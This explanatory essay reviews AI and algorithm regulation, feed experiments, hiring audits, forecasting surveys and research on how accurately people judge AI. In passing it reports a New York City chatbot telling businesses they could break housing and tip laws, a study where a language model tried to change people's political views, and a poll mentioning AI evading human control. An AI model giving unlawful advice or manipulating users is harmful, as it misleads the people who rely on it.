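Two trade associations for technology companies sued before the law took effect, and a court blocked most of it. The state defended the law with a second theory, that algorithms choose posts to keep people on the platform, with no human involvement. If so, the state argued, the feed does not express anyone's opinions and the First Amendment does not protect it. This theory is hard to reconcile with the claim that platforms impose liberal views. Hinkle pointed out that it also undermines the law's demand for consistent treatment, since a decision made entirely by a program fixed in advance could hardly be inconsistent.

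Hinkle found that people write rules about what a platform will promote or remove, and software orders much of what remains according to each user's habits. He concluded that the First Amendment therefore applies, although he thought a platform that mostly shows people whatever keeps them engaged might be open to more regulation. In 2024, the Supreme Court had considered the case and left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Whether a law survives can therefore depend on how a platform ranks posts, which outsiders usually can't determine.

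In June 2026, Hinkle refused to decide the case without a trial. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he scheduled a non-jury trial for September. Meanwhile, the parties have followed the injunction that an appeals court narrowed in 2022. That court objected to most of the restrictions on ranking and removal but accepted some milder duties, such as publishing moderation standards and telling users on request how many people saw their posts. Someone who suspects a shadow ban could use these view counts to notice a drop, but the counts wouldn't show what caused it.

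Florida has had more success with a law that doesn't regulate how platforms rank posts. The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court let the state enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The court thought the law probably restricted speech without regard to its content. Legislators can misjudge whether such a ban helps children, but they don't need to know how ranking works to write one that platforms can follow.

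### A feed without the algorithm

Other legislators want to let users turn off personalisation. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a US bill sponsored by Senator John Thune, would require large platforms to disclose their use of algorithms and offer a feed not curated by a "secret algorithm". A Senate committee approved it in August 2026 as part of the Kids Online Safety Act (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee*, 2026). Thune had added a similar amendment to that act three years earlier (Axios, 2023).

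The bill is not yet law. The House passed its own package in June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), it differs from the Senate's proposals on whether platforms should have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The right to an alternative feed could also be challenged in court, because an appeals court found in 2022 that the opt-out provision in Florida's law was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside, so the question is open.

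The word "secret" can also mislead. Earlier versions of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Algorithmic Choice and Transparency Act* (2025) called an algorithm "opaque" if it ranked posts using data about a person that the person had not deliberately provided for that purpose. A feed that ranked everything by total likes would not count as opaque, even if nobody outside the company knew the formula. The 2025 bill uses the more accurate term "input-transparent algorithm" and would make a feed of this type the default for the users it covers.

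The European Union's Digital Services Act already contains similar rules. It requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommendations, and requires the largest ones to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. Facebook and Instagram returned Dutch users who chose that option to the personalised feed every time they opened the app, which made the choice of little use. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop doing this.

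### What changes when people switch

These laws assume that a personalised feed influences people and that they can escape this influence by leaving the feed. Field experiments support the first assumption on X but give little support to the second.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

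Gauthier and colleagues tested both directions without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76% used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
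| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, but none of those in the second are. Given the sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.8 is roughly −4 to +2.4, so switching off did not reverse an effect as large as the 7.4-point change in opinions of Zelensky. Switching on made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of all the policy and news questions. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who switched on would score more conservative than a random person who stayed on the chronological feed about 53% of the time. Neither switch detectably affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

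Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after switching the algorithm off, so their chronological feeds still showed the activists' posts. This would also explain why Meta's users did not change, since most had presumably had an algorithmic feed for years. Alternatively, Facebook may have less political influence than X.

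A weakness of the comparison is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from those who had kept the default. The algorithm might have affected them more regardless of which feed they had used before. Randomly assigning new users to a feed when they open their accounts would test the explanation better.

If the explanation is right, offering experienced users a switch comes too late to undo much of the influence, and a chronological default for new users might do more. However, Thune's stated aims are transparency and control, which a law could achieve without changing anyone's politics. Few people are likely to use the control. All three of Li and colleagues' interviewees who switched personalisation off later switched it back on.

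### Audits and notices for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software, and state which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

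The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require auditors to check whether the software picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group, so someone who reads a favourable audit as proof that the software works would overestimate what the audit shows.

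Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 published notices. This doesn't show that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software has enough influence for the law to apply. An employer can say the law doesn't apply because its software only advises the people who decide.

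Enforcement has been weak too. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reports that the city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Applicants therefore can't treat the lack of a notice as evidence that no software is screening them.

The EU's AI Act goes further by classing recruitment software as high-risk. Developers must meet standards for accuracy and human oversight, and employers must tell applicants when they use such a system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

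Telling applicants only that AI will assess them may also lead them to present themselves as more analytical, as it did in Goergen and colleagues' experiments. New York City's requirement to name the characteristics being assessed might prevent this, but too few employers there publish notices to provide much evidence.

### A city chatbot that recommended breaking the law

An agency that overestimates a system's reliability could use it without enough checking. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, promoting it as a source of trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, 2024) reported that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers they could take a share of workers' tips. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online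 and strengthened its warning to check the answers.

The errors are well documented, and journalists found them by asking ordinary questions, so the city either had not tested such questions thoroughly or knew about the errors and launched anyway. The promotion resembles the database theory, which holds that a chatbot that draws on accurate pages should give accurate answers. Overestimation is a plausible but unproven cause of the failure, because officials may have understood the risk and wanted to look innovative.

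Answers would still need checking even if average accuracy were high. An agency chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month with 94% accuracy gives 600 wrong answers. A business owner who follows one could be fined. The warning may not help much, since participants in Seymour and colleagues' study seldom checked answers that came with links.

### Late rules and fixed thresholds

Underestimating what AI can do could delay rules until after the systems they cover are in use. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended purpose, such as hiring or policing, and included no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the final law of 2024 had a chapter on such models. Lawmakers may have added it partly because ChatGPT surprised them, though member governments had begun drafting provisions for general-purpose AI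 in late 2021.

The White House's move towards testing new models after Mythos is a better case, although some officials had already been working on a testing framework. To show that underestimation delayed that move, we would need to know that the same officials would have acted earlier if they had expected such a model.

Underestimation can also affect a rule's threshold. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. The thresholds serve somewhat different purposes, but both rely on a theory about how AI works, because they use computing power as a stand-in for capability.

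Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing it needs by two-thirds each year. Two years later, a developer could reproduce the ability with 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is far below California's threshold and just above Europe's. A legislator who expected slow progress would have set the threshold too high to cover that model. A very low threshold would avoid this mistake but might burden the developers of many harmless models. Both laws provide for revising their definitions, so they depend less on the initial threshold being right.

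Forecasts used for planning can become outdated just as quickly. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave an average probability of 38.6% to a "slow" scenario for 2030, in which AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, METR had measured a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on its own tasks. Those tasks are tidier than freelance work, and the scenario also required AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. Even so, AI may already have roughly reached the slow scenario for 2030 in 2026, at least in programming.

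### Agreeing about AI and disagreeing about policy

If wrong beliefs about capability were the main cause of bad policy, people who agreed about capability should mostly agree about what to do. Karger and colleagues tested part of this by surveying economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy in each case.

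In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists expected this to raise annual growth to 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Across the expert groups, respondents attributed roughly half of that fall to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. Without assuming any scenario, the median respondent in every group, including the public, forecast growth of 2.5%.

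A person's overall forecast depends both on how likely they think each scenario is and on what they think would happen in it. Suppose three economists all expect growth of 2% without rapid progress:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Second economist | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Third economist | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |

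The forecasts of the first two, who disagree about AI, differ by 0.2 points, while those of the first and third, who agree about AI but disagree about economics, differ by a full point. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the experts' real forecasts and found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views about the pace of progress.

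Sacher and colleagues' comparison of the public with Anthropic's staff seemed to show the opposite, but they put everyone's answers into the same economic model, so the difference between the two groups' implied growth rates couldn't reflect different views of economics. The two groups' views about AI were also unusually different. In Karger and colleagues' survey, there was more disagreement within each group than between the groups.

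The groups also wanted different policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three. Growth forecasts can't easily explain the difference, because the two groups' median forecasts were the same. The public may care more about economic security, or economists may doubt that a job guarantee would work, and more accurate beliefs about AI would not settle either disagreement.

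This evidence concerns economic policy. Beliefs about capability may affect rules on hacking or biological weapons more directly, because someone who thinks no model could help make a weapon has little reason to test whether one can.

### Do higher expectations increase support for rules?

The best test would be to change people's beliefs about what AI can do and then ask which policies they support. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) came close to this by randomly assigning about 2,400 American adults to read that transformative AI might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but their support for government action and their estimates of when job losses would happen changed little.

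The forecasts also barely changed what people expected, so the result is only weak evidence that beliefs about AI hardly affect policy preferences. The experiment was about jobs, so it provides little evidence about safety testing. A stronger version would show people what a current model can do, check that their estimates had changed, and then ask about specific rules.

Polls show that many people already support regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions. The institute argues for safety rules and recruited respondents from panels that people choose to join.

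Such answers are hard to interpret. The question with the highest support described standards that would stop AI from evading human control or being used to create bioweapons, and the alternative was to hold users responsible for anything illegal. The wording implied that AI might do these things, even to people who had never thought it could. Support also depends on the alternative. A ban on local data centres had 57% support when the other choice was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38% when the other choice included safety standards.

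Still, most people seem to want rules, even though the public expects slower progress than experts do. In the same poll, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review. Underestimating AI doesn't prevent people from supporting regulation. They may support it because they distrust the companies or dislike AI, which they can do without thinking AI is very capable. More accurate beliefs might affect how urgently people want regulation more than whether they want it.

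### Rules that don't need an informed public

Drug regulation doesn't depend on people who take medicines knowing how a drug trial works, and few of them could explain it. Perhaps AI regulation can also rely on testing and reporting, without anyone having to correct the public's beliefs. Three American state laws are partly designed this way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that, from January 2027, New York's law will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois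 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These duties reduce the need for accurate forecasts. A company has to report an incident whether or not legislators expected it, and a public framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. Auditors can check some of this without predicting when AI will match human researchers.

But the laws leave the hardest judgements about capability to the developers. Under SB 53, a company writes a framework that sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk and describes how it tests for them. If the company underestimates the model, it can follow the framework and still release something dangerous. An auditor who only checks compliance would not catch this. Incident reports don't help until something has gone wrong, and they depend on someone recognising it.

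Officials then have to decide how to act on the information. A report that a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack is of little use to someone who can't tell whether a search engine would have helped as much. Legislators also decide which companies the laws cover, how large the fines are and when to revise the definitions. Accurate beliefs therefore matter most among the developers, auditors and officials who make these decisions. Voters need much less accuracy, though they influence whether the laws pass and survive.

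## What makes people's judgements more accurate?

The best-supported way to improve people's judgements of an AI system is to have them predict its results and then tell them whether they were right. Explaining how the system works can help too, but sometimes it only changes how much people trust it. Few studies of lessons about AI have tested whether they help people predict what it can do. Most of these studies measured trust, willingness to use AI, or knowledge of facts about it.

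### Showing how a program works

Springer and Whittaker tried the E-meter, their program for rating how positive a text is, on 12 students in interviews and 41 other people online. Some used the version with coloured words and others the version without. The researchers measured how much the program violated people's expectations by the gap between how positive people thought their writing was and how positive they thought the program had rated it.

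In the online experiment, people's ratings of the program's accuracy roughly followed two lines:

overall rating only: 6.99 − 1.74 × gap

with coloured words: 5.59 − 0.68 × gap

When the program agreed with the user (a gap of 0), the colours lowered its accuracy rating from about 7.0 to 5.6. With a gap of 3, they raised it from about 1.8 to 3.5. The colours made no difference to the rating at a gap of about 1.3, though the exact point is uncertain with so few people. One user whose text included "I was not thrilled" saw that the program had counted "thrilled" as very positive.

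Springer and Whittaker describe the first effect as undermining users' confidence, but some of those users may have become more accurate about the program, because it did ignore the word "not" and its ratings were often far off. Users reassured by the colours may have been too forgiving. We can't tell, because the researchers asked people how accurate they thought the program was but didn't test whether they could predict its ratings.

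Hiding the workings can also make people overestimate a program. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 74 people use both versions of the E-meter. Beforehand, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred each version. Of the 37 who preferred the one without colours, about nine said it considered the context of their writing. Both versions ran the same model, which did not consider context. Knowing how the program worked would have corrected these people's mistake about what it could do.

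However, people can misread a correct explanation. The program treated "I" as slightly negative, and several interviewed students thought this was an error, although earlier research had linked frequent use of such words to low mood.

Springer and Whittaker therefore propose revealing detail in steps. The E-meter would first show only its overall rating and a button asking how it calculated the rating. The first press would bring up a one-sentence explanation, the second would show the few words that mattered most, and further presses would show the rest. This would spare people detail they don't want, but Springer and Whittaker had not yet tested it. People who are confident in a wrong theory may see no reason to press the button.

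### Programs that people can predict

Some programs are easy to predict even for people who know nothing about how they work. Popowski and colleagues argue that a program needs three properties for this. It is available if the idea behind its behaviour comes easily to mind, compact if people can think of that behaviour as one idea, and aligned if it applies the idea as they would.

They tested this with 1,250 Americans and 25 ways of ranking political posts. Each person studied a feed ranked in one of these ways, without being told how. They then practised predicting which of two posts would rank higher, with feedback, and finally did the same for new pairs without feedback. These are four of the rankings:

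| The feed puts first | Missing property | Why it is hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None | It isn't |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | Availability | Few people think of counting pronouns |
| Posts with the highest value of (likes − 20 × retweets) / views | Compactness | The formula doesn't match any familiar idea |
| Posts that a mediocre model rates as most caring | Alignment | The model often disagrees with people about what is caring |

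People predicted 85% of the pairs correctly when the ranking had all three properties and 54% when it lacked at least one. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. People did better on the hardest ranking with all three properties (80%) than on the easiest ranking that lacked at least one (62%).

The results support the prediction that people's accuracy does not depend on knowing the mechanism. One of the predictable rankings used GPT-4o to rate how factual each post sounded. Participants had no information about the model, but they could recognise a factual tone. They did little better than chance at predicting a ranking based on counting commas, which is a far simpler mechanism.

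A few people predicted well with the wrong theory. Two participants whose feed favoured first-person pronouns made nearly perfect predictions by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. Post age happened to match the ranking in this collection, but the theory would probably fail on other posts. A run of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the new cases differ from the old ones.

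The result for alignment is partly true by definition, since someone who knows the right idea and applies it as the program does will predict the program correctly. More surprisingly, people did little better than guessing when any one of the three properties was missing. Popowski and colleagues also caution that predicting a program's errors may require more than these properties, and often some knowledge of its internals. This is a serious limitation for judging frontier AI, because people most need to know when it will fail.

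A frontier model could have all three properties on a narrow task that it almost always does correctly, such as sorting posts into political and non-political ones. The idea that it gets these right is easy to think of and true. Across all tasks, however, no single familiar idea describes a model's strengths and weaknesses. People tend to judge by how hard a task is for humans, which is available and compact but poorly aligned with how hard the task is for the model.

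Developers could make a product more predictable by limiting it to tasks it does reliably, or by making it refuse in cases that users can recognise. This would give up some capability but might be worthwhile. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked better with a system that made more mistakes, as long as the mistakes were consistent.

### Teaching people about AI

Most studies of algorithm literacy, meaning how well people understand algorithms and cope with them, have not checked whether people's understanding is correct. Of the 169 works that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, 102 examined people's own understanding of algorithms, and only 15 compared it with established facts. Few tested the effects of teaching. In one that did, students in an 11-session after-school programme experimented with platforms they used, and their understanding improved as the course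 went on. Either the teaching or the results of their own experiments could have helped.

People who know less about AI are keener to use it, which might suggest that they overestimate it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this pattern in seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would let it write their assignments. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so students whose scores differed by ten questions would differ by about half a point in their ratings.

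But in another of the studies, with 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable. They were more likely to see it as magical, and Tully and colleagues think this explains their enthusiasm. A person can be amazed that a computer writes poems at all and still think the poems are bad. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor measure of how much people overestimate it.

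In the study by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable. Their ratings might be more accurate, since the public has underestimated AI in many forecasts. However, the researchers compared people's ratings with each other, not with AI test results. They also didn't teach anyone about AI, so the people who knew more may already have differed from the others before they learned about it.

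Trials of training have the advantage of random assignment, but they tend to measure things other than the accuracy of people's judgements. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4, or about 0.6 standard deviations). But the Rutgers survey found that people can feel informed about AI and still know little about it.

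*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a general warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views. The researchers asked participants about their views before and after the conversation. This is a good way to study resistance to persuasion, but someone could resist by rejecting everything a chatbot says, including what is true.

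More familiarity with AI may not always help. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, while those who are very familiar with AI may rely on it too much. But heavy use is not the same as knowledge, so this doesn't show that lessons make people overconfident.

The prediction about mechanisms has therefore survived, but mainly because so few teaching studies have tested it.

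### Predicting and being corrected

The evidence for feedback is stronger because researchers have measured whether it makes people's predictions more accurate. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its stated confidence. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. Each person did this 50 times and earned a one-cent bonus per correct judgement.

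The AI was simulated and the numbers of dots were equal, so people could succeed only by learning what its confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

| What the AI's confidence was like | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

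People learned to correct for an overconfident AI about as well as for an underconfident one. The reversed group had to give up a basic assumption about confidence, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers model this learning with an equation for how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right (v), given its stated confidence (c):

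log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is the weight they give its stated confidence. At the start, b averaged about 0.60 and w about 0.69. When the AI's stated confidence is 90%, someone with those values thinks it has an 89% chance of being right. If it turns out to be wrong, the person lowers both b and w in proportion to their surprise. With a learning rate of 0.2, they would estimate about a 75% chance the next time the AI's stated confidence is 90%.

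Feedback also seems to get rid of bad theories. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people decided which of two texts an AI had written. Those told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65% correct, and the others averaged 55%. Nobody who got feedback was consistently wrong, but several people without it were, probably because they kept using a bad rule.

Li and Steyvers' participants had favourable conditions for learning, because they saw 50 results in about nine minutes, all on the same task and from an AI that never changed. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a contract may not discover a mistake for years, and by then the company will have replaced the model. Feedback on contracts may also teach the lawyer little about how well the model handles tax questions.

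More accurate beliefs don't always change what people do with an AI's advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received extra information had somewhat more accurate beliefs about how often one type of AI recommendation was right. But they revised their own estimates in response to the AI's advice much as the other participants did.

### What a demonstration can correct

Officials sometimes see demonstrations of AI. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) describes live ones given by research teams in a House office building. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the organisation CivAI has presented to state lawmakers and to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Good evidence on whether such events make officials' beliefs more accurate is hard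 to find.

A demonstration is a good way to correct the belief that AI can't do a task at all, but it is much weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose an AI agent completes a task on 20% of its attempts, and a visitor expects 5%. If the presenters record ten attempts, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one success to show. A visitor who sees only that success might raise their estimate to 90%, going from 15 points too low to 70 points too high.

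Because of human projection, seeing the agent succeed at a hard task may also lead the visitor to overrate it on easier ones, while a demonstration chosen to make AI look foolish can lead the visitor to underrate it.

People can also become more confident without any sign that they have become more accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

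Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. This group's confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. We don't know whether their judgement improved, because they had heard a talk rather than seen a model work, and nobody can yet check their estimates.

A better demonstration would borrow from the feedback experiments. The presenters would choose ten tasks in advance, including some that look easy, and each official would write down the AI's chance of success on each one. The officials would then watch all the attempts, see how far off their estimates were, and try again with ten new tasks to find out whether they had learned anything.

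### A report that a non-specialist could use

Most people will never run such tests and have to rely on someone else's results. Asking the model about itself is a poor substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. The correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.04 when a model had only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 when it also had its own measured record, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. A different model that read the same records did better (0.28) than the models did with their own, so the useful information was in the records.

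A useful report of such results would tell a non-specialist what the task was, how often the system succeeded, under what conditions, when, and how it typically fails. Take METR's result for the Mythos preview, an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A reader who doesn't know the term could take this to mean that the model works for three hours before it stops, or that it can do 80% of a person's job. The same result could look like this:

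| What the reader needs to know | Result for the Mythos preview |
|---|---|
| Task | Self-contained jobs, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person new to the project about three hours |
| Success rate | About four in five, and lower for longer jobs |
| Conditions | A computer could score the results, unlike those of much office work |
| Date | May 2026, so newer models may do much better |
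| Typical failures | Not clear from the time horizon. On more open-ended work, models that METR tested in November produced nothing its staff found useful when they had to design new tests of AI |

The row on failures matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, but it is the least satisfactory. METR or the developer could improve it by adding a few typical failures, especially on jobs that look easy, and saying whether the model gave any sign that something had gone wrong. Regulators could ask for the same details in the safety documents that some states already require.

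This format is only a proposal, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give some officials the original figure and others the table, then ask both groups how likely the model is to complete each of 20 jobs for which METR already has results. If the table didn't clearly reduce the average absolute error, the format would need to change.
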